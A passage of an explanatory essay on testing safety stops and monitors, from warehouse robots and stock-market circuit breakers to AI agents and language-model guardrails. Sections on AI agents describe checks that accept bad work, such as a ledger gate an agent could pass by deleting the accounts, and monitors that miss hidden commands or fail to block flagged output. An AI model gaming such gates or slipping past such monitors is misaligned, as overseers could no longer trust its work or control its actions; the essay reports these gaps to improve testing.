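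To check whether the alarms were useful, they also reran the 85 scenarios in which only dual stress had given an alarm in time, with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them (96.5%), which is good evidence that the alarms came early enough. But the researchers had selected these scenarios because the alarm came before the calculated deadline, so the reruns mainly confirm that the calculation was right.

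Chahine and colleagues acknowledge that the reruns also lack a matched control, in which the car brakes just as hard at moments without an alarm. The other cars followed fixed paths and didn't react, so braking at almost any earlier time might have let them pass. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing and how much from braking at all.

Late measurements have a similar effect to a late alarm. In one study, delaying every measurement by 0.1 seconds without changing the thresholds raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 969. Testers who measure a deadline with fast laboratory sensors may overestimate how much time the robot will have in the warehouse.

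### The deadline depends on the response

A system can respond to an alarm in ways other than stopping, and another response may still work when a stop no longer does, or the reverse. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this using simulated robot arms controlled by learned models that turned camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation and the controller every few steps, so they could return to any checkpoint and try something different. They did this 128,340 times.

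From each checkpoint, they tried both letting the robot continue and running a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm froze, in some cases lowered and released what it was holding, pulled back, and handed control back to the learned model. They called a checkpoint recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least an even chance of completing the task in the remaining time. The last recoverable checkpoint is the deadline for a useful alarm.

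One of the controllers failed 66 tasks in the main tests. Only 14 of these failures had a checkpoint from which the robot could recover by just continuing, while 33 had one from which the recovery routine worked. The median deadline for recovery was step 44 of 220 for continuing and step 64 for the routine. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for a while, but this happened at step 133 on average, when it was usually too late to rescue the task.

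The deadline was so early that an alarm at a random time would also have missed it in about 73% of recoverable failures, so a badly set threshold may not be to blame. In 32 of the 66 failures, neither response had an even chance from any checkpoint. No threshold could have made the alarm useful for these two responses, though a third response might have worked. With a deliberately weakened controller, the routine left fewer failures with a recoverable checkpoint, 41 out of 87 instead of 51.

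These deadlines apply to finishing a task. A safe-stop only has to prevent harm, and it may still do that long after the task has failed. An arm that has failed a stacking task by dropping a block can still stop before it hits someone. For an AI agent, too, the deadline depends on the harm. OpenAI's rule, described in the first section, gives responders up to 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false. If the agent needs five minutes to copy stolen data to an outside computer, a pause after 30 minutes comes too late to prevent that theft, though it may prevent later ones.

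### Why the cheapest monitor may be a silent one

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also used the logs to calculate whether it is worthwhile to stop a robot when a monitor raises an alarm. They didn't replay the stops, but assumed that someone resets the robot after each one and it starts again. The calculation counts each reset as a loss of 1 and the time taken by a typical successful attempt as a loss of 0.1.

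Under this weighting of steps and resets, one false stop cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones. The progress monitor stopped failing attempts at step 133 instead of letting them run to step 220, which saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false stop added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot needed a reset and a new attempt at a task it would have completed.

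The break-even rate is the share of successful attempts that the monitor can interrupt before it costs more than it saves:

*f* = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × *h* × *g* / *c*

Here *q* is the share of attempts that fail, *h* is the share of failures that the monitor catches, *g* is the saving from a correct stop, and *c* is the loss from a false one. For this monitor, *q* was 13.7% and *h* was 87.9%, so it would break even if it stopped about 1% of successful attempts. It actually stopped 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, it would save about 11 resets by stopping failures early and lose about 78 through false stops. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would lose more than it saved if it interrupted more than about 2% to 3% of successful attempts.

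For each of eight combinations of a monitor and a response, the researchers then chose the threshold that minimised cost on a separate set of runs. In five of the eight, this threshold produced no alarms on new runs. Only one combination had a lower estimated cost than never intervening, and the difference was well within the margin of error. So a careful developer acting in good faith can tune a threshold to minimise cost and end up with a monitor that never fires.

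But this calculation counted only time and resets. All 262 failures in the study ran out of time, and none of them hurt anyone. If each failure had also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm had come early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%. The same monitor, with the same false alarms, would then be worth using. If the damage were an injury, the rate would be much higher still. When a developer says a threshold is optimal, an assessor should therefore ask which harms the calculation included.

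Whether a monitor is worth using also depends on how often failures occur. In three of six evaluations with weakened controllers, which failed more often, one type of monitor did better than never intervening. Stress tests usually contain more failures than normal operation, so a threshold that is worth using in tests may not be in the warehouse, and its owner may be tempted to raise it.

Conventional scores would have hidden much of this. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues rated the monitors by five common measures of detection and timing, and the results were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. But when they compared the monitors with never intervening on cost, none of the 15 comparisons favoured the monitors. Some of the detection scores were also misleading. Every failed attempt ran to the time limit, so a score that only counted steps could perfectly separate failures from successes once the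 attempts were over.

### Choosing a threshold for a stated risk

Designers can also decide how much risk they will accept and use data to work out the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, using a method called conformal risk control. A second model reads the output as it appears and estimates how likely it is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the estimate falls below the threshold.

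Applied to the robot, the method needs a set of *n* demands with recorded danger scores. For any threshold, the designers can count the number *k* of these demands that the trigger would have missed. They then take the highest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the acceptable probability of missing a demand. The added 1 allows for the next demand, which the designers haven't yet seen.

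With the 100 demands in the first table and a limit of 5%, *k* can be at most 4. A threshold of 0.6 is acceptable because it misses three demands, but 0.7 misses eight, so the right setting lies between them. A limit of 1% allows no misses, which requires a threshold below 0.5 and causes at least about 2,000 false stops a year. If the designers decide that this is too many, they have to openly accept a higher ε.

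Under the formula, even a trigger that catches every demand needs at least 19 demands to meet a 5% limit and 999 to meet a limit of one in a thousand. With no demands, the formula's left side is 1, so no threshold meets any limit below 100%.

This guarantee holds on average over the sets of demands the designers might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce too permissive a threshold. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter version, which limits how often this happens but needs more data. For example, with the confidence bounds from the second section, a 5% limit with 95% confidence would require 59 demands without a miss, compared with 19 for the average guarantee.

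The same method can limit false alarms instead of missed detections, and designers need to be clear about which they have limited, because a monitor that never fires satisfies any limit on false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on missed detections. In their experiments, the method kept both kinds of error close to or below the chosen limit, though a low limit on missed detections led to many false alarms.

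How many needed stops the monitor catches, for a given rate of needless ones, depends on the quality of its signal. When the monitor watched a language model solve mathematical problems and could interrupt about 30% of the correct solutions, it caught more than 90% of the wrong ones using a specially trained verifier, but only about half using the model's confidence in its own words. Calibrating the threshold can't make up for a weak signal. If the designers insist on few missed demands anyway, the robot will stop constantly.

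Like the confidence bounds in the second section, the guarantee requires test cases to have the same distribution as cases in real use, and stress tests often break this condition. The study of robot arms shows how large the error can be, although it set thresholds in a simpler way. The target was 5% false alarms, but the progress monitor reached 7.25% on new runs, and another monitor reached 26.5% on tasks missing from the tuning data.

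Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers the average over all demands. If crouching workers make up 3% of demands, a trigger can miss every one of them and still meet a 5% limit.

Timing is also a problem, because Schirmer and colleagues count an unsafe output as detected if the alarm comes at any point before the end. Their monitor typically caught wrong solutions about halfway through, early enough to save the reader some time, but the guarantee would have been the same if every alarm had come at the last word. Robot designers can correct this by counting an alarm after the deadline as a miss when they calculate *k*. Lowering the threshold never delays an alarm, so the rest of the method still works.

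### Circuit breakers in stock markets

Stock exchanges also have a safe-stop, called a circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move too far, to give buyers and sellers time to think. In 2010, the market-wide circuit breakers in the United States were set to trigger when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 10%, 20% and 30%.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered within minutes. About 30 S&P 500 companies lost at least 10% of their value within five minutes. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from those just before the fall. The US Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that none of the market-wide circuit breakers triggered (SEC, 2010), although the Dow was down by about 9% at its lowest point.

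The breakers did not trigger partly because the threshold was permissive and partly because the index they tracked was a poor measure of the danger. The SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains that the fall was not broad enough to trigger them. An average of 30 large companies can fall by a tolerable amount while individual shares collapse. The regulator and the exchanges addressed both problems. They first introduced a five-minute pause for any single share in the S&P 500 that moved by 10% or more within five minutes, and later extended it to more shares. In 2013, they lowered the market-wide thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20% and based them on the S&P 500. The 7% threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020.

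The bulletin also describes the old market-wide threshold as "rarely triggered". That alone doesn't show it was too high, since nobody wants the whole market to stop often. 6 May was better evidence, because many people thought trading should have stopped that day.

A threshold can also be set too low, as China's was in January 2016. Its new stock market circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, prices fell far enough to trigger both halts. The same happened on 7 January, when trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

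Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, pushing prices towards the threshold. The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so traders who returned after the first halt had reason to sell quickly. If this explanation is right, the threshold itself helped to produce the danger signal. But prices were also falling for other reasons, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the rule. The two cases don't show that 7% is right and 5% is wrong, since the markets and their other rules also differed.

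### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Some AI safeguards have written thresholds for when a company must report an incident or strengthen its protections. People rather than machines judge whether a threshold has been met, but the threshold can still be too permissive or be met too late.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten past incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents would have led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. The five included a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code.

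Two of the other escalations are less clear. One concerned sexualised images of real people that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The other concerned psychological harm to chatbot users. Each image or conversation fell below the severity threshold of level 4 out of 5, so the assessors could escalate these cases under the criteria only by treating many small events as one. Even then, neither case met the scale's numerical description of level 4 in any single category of harm. Their escalation therefore seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement, and other assessors might have decided differently.

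The three incidents without a response are hard to judge because there was no independent standard for when a response was required. In one, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. The criteria excluded the case because AI hadn't caused the shooting, but someone who thinks a flagged threat like this should always lead to a response would call it a missed demand.

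Gomez and colleagues then looked for similar weaknesses in existing law. Most of the triggers in the EU's AI Act and in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, require harm to have occurred already. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A report made after the harm may help prevent the next incident, but it is too late to prevent this one. The developer may also never learn of the harm, because it happens outside the company's systems. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

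Rules designed for single events also work badly for continuous harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The weekly count would always exceed a fixed threshold below that number and might never reach one above it. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the trigger should be an unusual change in the rate, as it is when banks monitor fraud losses. That requires a reliable baseline, which would take a lot of data and agreed definitions of harm.

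Developers also set thresholds for themselves in frontier safety frameworks, documents describing how they will manage severe risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. The frameworks are supposed to contain two kinds of threshold. One sets how dangerous a model's abilities can become before it needs more protection, and the other sets how well that protection must work.

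One criterion is whether the developer explains its methods and justifies the claim that the second kind of threshold "will not be crossed unnoticed", which in practice means noticing when safeguards have become too weak. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 50%, the highest score. Four others scored 25%, Microsoft scored 10%, and Amazon, xAI and Magic scored zero.

The thresholds were often too vague to test. Many frameworks used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", and none gave a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. When a threshold is vague, an outsider can't tell whether a developer that reports no crossing has a safe model or has set a high bar for what counts as meaningful. Seven of the 12 also scored 10% or less on how regularly they commit to testing their models,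 and a model can cross even a precise threshold between tests.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42, one of the 12 developers, write its framework. Developers also revise their frameworks, so the scores apply only to the versions assessed. In those versions, both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. Such a clause can make a threshold more permissive even though the model is as dangerous as before.

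## Would the stop work if it were needed?

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a dormant fault such as a loose cable between the robot's trigger and brakes can keep it from stopping. When a drive motor fails, the robot stands still in the aisle and someone calls a technician, but nobody notices a loose cable until the robot has to stop for a worker.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

Engineers look for dormant faults with proof tests. *Emergency Stop Proof Test*, an observatory's maintenance page, quotes the standard IEC 61508, which defines a proof test as a periodic test that detects failures in a safety system so that someone can restore the system to an as-new state or close to it. A technician could test the warehouse robot by pushing a dummy into its path once a month and checking that it makes a safe-stop.

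Let *u* be the rate at which dangerous faults arise that only a test or a demand would reveal, and let *T* be the time between tests. Suppose each test finds every such fault and the technician repairs it at once. At time *t* after a test, the probability that the safe-stop no longer works is 1 − e^(−*ut*), which is very close to *ut* when *ut* is small. It rises in almost a straight line from zero just after one test to *uT* just before the next, so its average is

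*p* ≈ *u* × *T* / 2.

This is the average probability of failure on demand, the probability that the safe-stop doesn't work when a demand comes at a random time. The table gives it for a rate of one fault per million hours. The last row uses 20 years because the drive manufacturer ABB gives that as the working life of safety components.

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand |
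|---|---|
| One month | 0.00037 |
| Three months | 0.0011 |
| One year | 0.0044 |
| No tests for 20 years | 0.083 |

At one fault per million hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots would have about nine faults a year, even though a single robot would run for an average of 114 years before it had one. Suppose each robot faces one demand a month and nobody notices when a robot fails to stop. The fleet would then miss about 53 demands a year with yearly tests and about four with monthly ones. If someone notices the first missed demand and repairs the robot, the fleet would still miss about eight a year with yearly tests, and each of those faults would be discovered only when a worker in the aisle needed the robot to stop.

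The formula underestimates the probability of failure if the tests miss some faults. A technician who presses a test button on the trigger, for example, checks the cable and the brakes but not the sensor. If monthly tests find 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden for 20 years, the average probability of failure is about 0.009, twice as high as with yearly tests that find everything. The formula also leaves out faults present from the start, such as wiring mistakes, which don't become more likely over time.

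### How often machinery needs testing

CNB/M coordinates Europe's notified bodies, the organisations that assess machines against EU safety law. Its *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2024) include one on safety functions with two channels that switch their outputs with relays or contactors. The sheet calls for a test at least every month if the function must meet the highest reliability level for machinery (PL e or SIL 3, depending on the standard), and at least every 12 months at the next level down (PL d or SIL 2). The machine should preferably start the test itself, or at least remind the user to run it.

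*Emergency Stop Proof Test* quotes the same intervals from ISO 14119, a standard for interlocks, which keep a machine from running while a guard is open. Many interlocks can check themselves each time someone opens the guard. If people rarely open it, a fault can go unnoticed for longer, so the standard calls for additional measures.

With two channels, either can stop the machine on its own, so the first fault is harder to notice because the machine still stops normally. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed is about (*ut*)², which averages (*uT*)²/3 between tests. At one fault per million hours in each channel, the average is 2.6 in 100,000 with yearly tests and 1.8 in ten million with monthly ones. Testing 12 times as often reduces the probability by a factor of 144. In practice, the benefit is smaller because a single cause can disable both channels.

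ABB points out that the sheet concerns electromechanical outputs, which the safe torque off circuit in its inverters doesn't have. But electronic drives can need regular stops for a different reason. According to SEW-EURODRIVE's *Requirements for the operation of the STO safety sub-function*, its drives run their advanced self-checks only when the stop signal changes, so a drive that goes a year without a stop request misses the full self-check all year. The user must therefore request a stop at least every three months at the highest level, and every 12 months at the next.

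Brakes may need more frequent tests. CNB/M's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), written for the EU's new Machinery Regulation, did not yet include the monthly and yearly intervals in May 2026, but they do cover brakes on certain machines that bend sheet metal. Where the stopping time matters, the brake needs testing whenever the machine powers up or changes its mode of operation, and at least every eight hours in automatic mode. If the machine is stationary during the test, the manufacturer must also show that the brake would stop it in time when it is moving under the worst conditions. Similarly, a brake that holds the warehouse robot on a slope may still take too long to stop it at 2 m/s with a full load.

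Testing everything this thoroughly takes time, and the observatory has many emergency stop buttons. *Emergency Stop Proof Test* proposes testing the complete stop first and then checking separately that each button triggers it. Every button should be tested at least once a year. Splitting the tests this way is sensible as long as the two sets overlap, since a fault in a part that neither covers would stay hidden.

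### The switch at Buncefield

In December 2005, a safe-stop failed at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, even though people had been testing it. *Buncefield*, the Competent Authority's official 2011 investigation report, describes how this happened.

Petrol began flowing into a tank on the evening of Saturday 10 December. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck, but the tank continued to fill. The gauge's three alarms relied on its reading, so none could sound. An independent switch at a higher level should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm, but it did neither. By 5:37, petrol was overflowing. It formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded shortly after six. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

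The switch worked normally when its test lever was horizontal. Raising the lever set off the alarm as if the tank were full, and lowering it disabled the switch. The lower position was only for customers who installed the switch to detect low levels, and it had no use at Buncefield. The manufacturer intended a padlock to hold the lever horizontal but didn't explain this to the installers, who left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was there to prevent tampering. After the periodic tests, the lever was either already in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

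Each test could show that the alarm circuit worked and then leave the switch unable to trigger it. The formula for the average probability of failure does not help in that case, because the probability is close to 1 between tests however short the interval. More frequent tests would have given more chances to leave the lever in the wrong place. A proof test should therefore end with a check that the safeguard is back in operation. After the explosion, the manufacturer also added a pin that keeps the lever from dropping below horizontal.

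Like the switch, the red emergency stop button on the control-room screens had a dormant fault. It was supposed to close all the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Some supervisors didn't know this, and the maintenance contractor never tested the button.

The switch would be needed only if the ordinary controls failed, and they were failing often. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and supervisors or contractors had freed it without finding the cause. The Competent Authority notes that the gauge was unreliable and the switch was frequently disabled, and that each fault made the site more dependent on the other device. An assessor who looked only at the record of overflows would have missed both problems.

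### Seeded demands for the robot

The warehouse testers can find out whether the safe-stop works by pushing a dummy into the robot's path at a distance where normal braking is too weak but a safe-stop is still in time. At 2 m/s, that is between 0.8 and 2 metres, less the distance the robot travels while the trigger reacts. The test runs from the moment the dummy enters the path until the robot stands still, so it covers the sensor, score, threshold, cable and brakes together.

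If the robot stops correctly in all 59 independent seeded demands, its miss rate on similar demands is at most 5% with 95% confidence, by the zero-event bound from the second section.

We can also use the result to update the assessor's beliefs. After 100 runs without a stop, the first assessor in the third section put the probability of a defective trigger at 24.4%. Suppose a sound trigger stops on 99% of the seeded demands and a defective one on 80%. The chance of 59 correct stops is then 55% with a sound trigger and about two in a million with a defective one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a defective trigger falls from 24.4% to about one in a million.

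Even a sound trigger has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59. If it misses exactly one, the probability of a defective trigger is still only about one in 36,000 under the same assumptions, but the upper bound on the miss rate rises to 7.8%. The testers should look closely at the scene in which the robot failed to stop, since the robot may always fail in scenes of that kind.

The robot also has to keep running in harmless situations. A trigger that stops for everything would score 59 out of 59, so testers need to include scenes that seem to require a stop but don't, such as a dummy standing just beside the robot's path. The 100 stress runs produced no false stops, which is already evidence that the trigger doesn't stop for everything.

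### Why one in a million is too optimistic

The figure depends on the assumption that every defective trigger misses a fifth of the seeded demands. If a defective trigger misses only 5% of them, 59 correct stops reduce the probability that the trigger is defective only to about 2.8%.

Some defects might not show up in the seeds. Suppose the sensor fails to detect crouching people and all 59 dummies are standing. A trigger with this defect does as well on the seeds as a sound one, so the test provides no evidence about whether the defect is present. If the assessor thinks that even one in 20 possible defects is of this kind, the probability of a defective trigger can't fall below about 1.6%, however many standing dummies the testers add. That is more than ten thousand times one in a million. The testers would do better to vary the seeds to represent people who crouch, carry boxes, come from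 the side or wear dark clothes in dim light.

The result shows only that the cable was in place on the day of the test. A dormant fault can develop the day after, so seeded demands have to be repeated at intervals, like any other proof test.

The seeds can't rule out mild tests. With a defective trigger almost ruled out, its 24.4% is divided among the other three explanations. The probability of mild tests rises from 49% to 65%, of a robust system from 24% to 32%, and of luck from 2% to 3%. The seeds test how the trigger responds to a demand, but they don't show how often the controller would get into one by itself or whether the 100 stress runs resembled a real warehouse.

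### Breaking parts on purpose

Fault injection tests what the robot does when a part fails. Testers might unplug the sensor, stop the trigger's software or freeze the danger score at 0.2. A well-designed robot detects the fault and either makes a safe-stop or refuses to start.

A frozen score is harder to detect than an unplugged sensor, whose signal disappears, because 0.2 is a normal value. The stuck gauge at Buncefield posed the same problem, since its reading was plausible but had stopped changing. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the measured level didn't match the amount of fuel coming in. If testers had frozen the reading during a delivery, they would have seen that the installed version couldn't.

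Fault injection also checks the seeded demands. The testers can disconnect the trigger and repeat the 59 scenes with dummies. The robot should now fail to stop in time in all of them. If it still stops in time in 40, its controller could handle those scenes without the safe-stop, and only the other 19 required it. With 19 correct stops instead of 59, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 15%. If the robot hits the dummy and the test oracle still records a correct stop, the oracle is faulty.

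### Checks on AI agents that accept anything

Testers can plant errors in an AI agent's work to see whether the software that checks it detects them. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this with their own system in *Bounded Loops*. An agent works on a task, such as correcting a set of accounts, and a separate check called a gate accepts or rejects the result. The agent can try again until its work passes or its budget runs out. A gate that accepts bad work is like a safe-stop that fails to trigger when it is needed.

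Their catalogue contained 69 such tasks, all of which had passed review. They tested 57 of them with planted errors and found 47 defects. They attribute all 47 to vacuity, the problem behind the vacuous passes in the fourth section. But by their own breakdown, 34 of the defects let bad work through, some even after a partial repair, while 11 recorded a rejection as a failure of the gate to run and two rejected good work.

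One gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it checked only citations to the series of law reports on its list, so an invented citation to any other series passed.

After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues planted 209 errors, and the gates caught every one. Programs made 171 of the errors by mechanically altering correct work. Five AI agents wrote the other 38 after seeing what each task was for, but not how its gate worked. With 95% confidence, the gates wrongly accept no more than 1.8% of errors of these kinds.

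But the authors had used the same planted errors to find and repair the gates' defects. When they planted a new kind of error without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3% of them. Luck can't explain the difference, since gates that accept 23.3% of errors would almost never catch 209 in a row. The gates had become good at catching the old errors specifically. Testers who adjust a robot's trigger until it passes 59 seeded demands should therefore use a new set to measure how well it works.

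An engineer who writes both a gate and the errors planted to test it will tend to think of the same problems for both. To prevent this, Bhardwaj and colleagues had software check that the programs making the errors couldn't read or run the gates. They concede that information can still leak through shared reference data or the engineer's memory. In the warehouse, someone who hasn't seen the trigger's design should choose where the dummies go.

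If the testers discard every seed that the robot didn't react to, any trigger will get a perfect score. Missing results can have the same effect. In an early round of the study, 84 of 233 altered pieces of work returned the message that the gate couldn't run. These dropped out of the calculation, and the remaining results looked perfect. Another mistake in the measuring software left out 23 of the 57 tasks without recording them as errors or exclusions. A report of 59 correct stops by the robot should also include the number of seeded runs the testers started. If they started 70 and the log is missing for 11, the robot may have failed to stop in some of those 11 runs.

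Replacing part of the system in a test is risky for a similar reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested an installer in a simulated environment that always allowed the installation. Many real computers blocked it, so the installer passed the test even though it was broken. A tester who replaces the robot's brakes with simulated brakes that always engage on command would make the same mistake.

*Bounded Loops* is a preprint by independent researchers about their own software, so we can't infer from its figures of 47 defects and 23.3% how common such faults are elsewhere. The problem with the second set of errors is easier to generalise, because any developer who repeatedly repairs a system against one set of tests can run into it.

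### Monitors that run without the evidence they need

A monitor can also stop being useful because the software around it has changed. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 cases from 11 groups of software projects used to build or protect AI applications. In each case, the application and its monitor both ran, but either the monitor didn't receive information it needed or its finding didn't lead to the right action.

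A detector in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for restricting what a language model can say, found a forbidden pattern in the model's output and reported a match. Nothing connected that report to the decision to block the output, so the toolkit let it through. A better detector wouldn't have helped, because the fault, like the robot's loose cable, was in the link between detecting a problem and acting on it.

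Liao groups the cases by where the connection first broke:

| Where the connection broke | Example |
|---|---|
| The evidence was in a different place | The label that a monitor relied on was attached to a message, but not to the forbidden action inside it |
| The finding didn't lead to an action | A detector reported a match, but the output went through |
| The monitor relied on the wrong source | The text looked harmless, while separate data contained the agent's real command |
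| The application accepted a new kind of input | A monitor that read text didn't inspect images or text that arrived in a live stream |

To confirm each case, Liao placed a harmless marker, such as a fake password or the name of a forbidden tool, only at the suspected break in the connection. He ran the same test on the versions just before and after the repair. When a case involved an action, he recorded both whether the monitor received the marker and whether the right action followed. The robot's testers can make the same distinction by logging the danger score and the brakes separately during a seeded demand. If the score reaches 0.9 and the brakes stay open, they know to examine the path from the score to the brakes.

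In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected a point where the software was supposed to enforce a rule, for example by blocking an output. In the other four, it affected later checks, safety prompts or records. Liao selected cases that he could reproduce reliably from public repairs, so they don't show how common such faults are, and they exclude any that nobody has found yet.

Each comparison starts with a version that already had the fault, and Liao notes that none of the cases includes an earlier version that worked. The study therefore doesn't establish that the 18 monitors worked until the software changed. Eight of the cases involve new kinds of input that an existing safety rule should have covered.

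For software, though, monthly testing is a poor schedule. The formula for proof tests assumes that faults arise at a steady rate, as they roughly do in many electronic parts, but software faults tend to arrive with updates. If an update disconnects a monitor the day after its monthly test, the system will run for about four weeks without protection. Developers should therefore repeat the seeded demands after every update that could affect the monitor, including updates to parts that only pass information to it.

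They also need to test the action that follows an alert. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed (see the first section). A test that ended at the alert would have counted this as a success.

### When the stop itself causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

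The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the accident for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to make the car pull over after a side collision instead of staying where it was. The car had already stopped when it began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state described in the first section.

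Pulling over is often the right response, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another accident. Here, the software misunderstood what had happened, so it selected the wrong manoeuvre and carried it out. A test that checks only whether the car ends up stationary would have recorded a success. The test oracle also has to check what happens between the order to stop and the standstill, and whether anyone is near or under the vehicle.

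Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a collision like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testers would need to cover about 30 million to 300 million miles of ordinary driving to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one such crash. They could recreate the situation with a dummy in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

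## When is "unsafe" the right verdict?

Suppose an assessor must judge the warehouse robot from its 100 runs without a stop or a collision. People disagree about which of the three verdicts from the first section ("shown safe", "shown unsafe" or "not shown safe") fits such a record, partly because they disagree about who has to prove what.

### Three positions on the burden of proof

One position is that a system counts as unsafe until someone shows it is safe. Engineers of reactor protection systems and aircraft software work more or less by this rule. They expect the developer to provide an assurance case, which should give "justifiable confidence" in a claim such as safety (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*). The best argument for this rule is that the manufacturer knows how the trigger works, can run more tests and profits from the sale, while a worker in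 the aisle bears only the risk. If other people had to prove the danger, a manufacturer could protect itself by testing gently and never checking whether any run contained a demand.

The opposite position is that a system is unsafe only if there is positive evidence of danger. Some AI law works this way once a system is in use. Gomez and colleagues found that most incident triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require harm to have already happened. The best argument for this position is that "unsafe" is a claim about the robot, and a safe robot would produce the same log. Rejecting a safe robot can also do harm, for example if the warehouse keeps using forklifts that injure more people.

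The remaining position is that a record without stops warrants the verdict "not shown safe". Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of the standard theory of hypothesis tests, allowed for an "undecidable" region between accepting and rejecting a hypothesis. Mayo (2025) says in *Severe Testing* that this region is usually left out for simplicity. The verdict "not shown safe" claims no more than the log supports, and the manufacturer learns from it that evidence is missing. But it doesn't settle whether to switch the robots on, which the warehouse manager still has to decide.

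These positions conflict less once we separate the claim that the robot is dangerous from the decision not to approve it. "Unsafe until shown safe" is hard to defend as a factual claim, because an assessor's ignorance doesn't make the robot more dangerous, but it can be a sensible rule for approval. People who insist on evidence of danger are right about the factual claim, but wrong if they treat the lack of such evidence as a reason to approve the robot.

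### Could the test have exposed the fault?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that results support a claim only if they agree with it and the test was very likely to produce results that fit the claim less well if it were false. She calls that probability the severity with which the claim has passed. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) gives the example of a student with a high score in a difficult exam. The score is good evidence that she has mastered the material, because a student who hadn't would almost never do so well.

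The 100 runs in which the safe-stop never triggered would have gone the same way whether it worked or was broken. The claims "the safe-stop works" and "the safe-stop is broken" both agree with those runs, but each passes with a severity of zero. Severity therefore supports the verdict "not shown safe".

Weaker claims do pass, and the zero-event formula from the second section gives their severity. If a reliable check of the video found no demands, the claim "fewer than 3% of runs like these contain a demand" passes with a severity of just over 95%. The claim "the robot misses at most 5% of demands" has a severity of 0% with no seeded demands, 40% after 10 correct stops and 95% after 59.

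Neyman gave similar advice in the 1950s. Mayo and Spanos quote him calling it "a little rash" to consider a hypothesis confirmed because a test failed to reject it. He first wanted to know how likely the test was to detect an error of the size that mattered, and suggested 95% as satisfactory.

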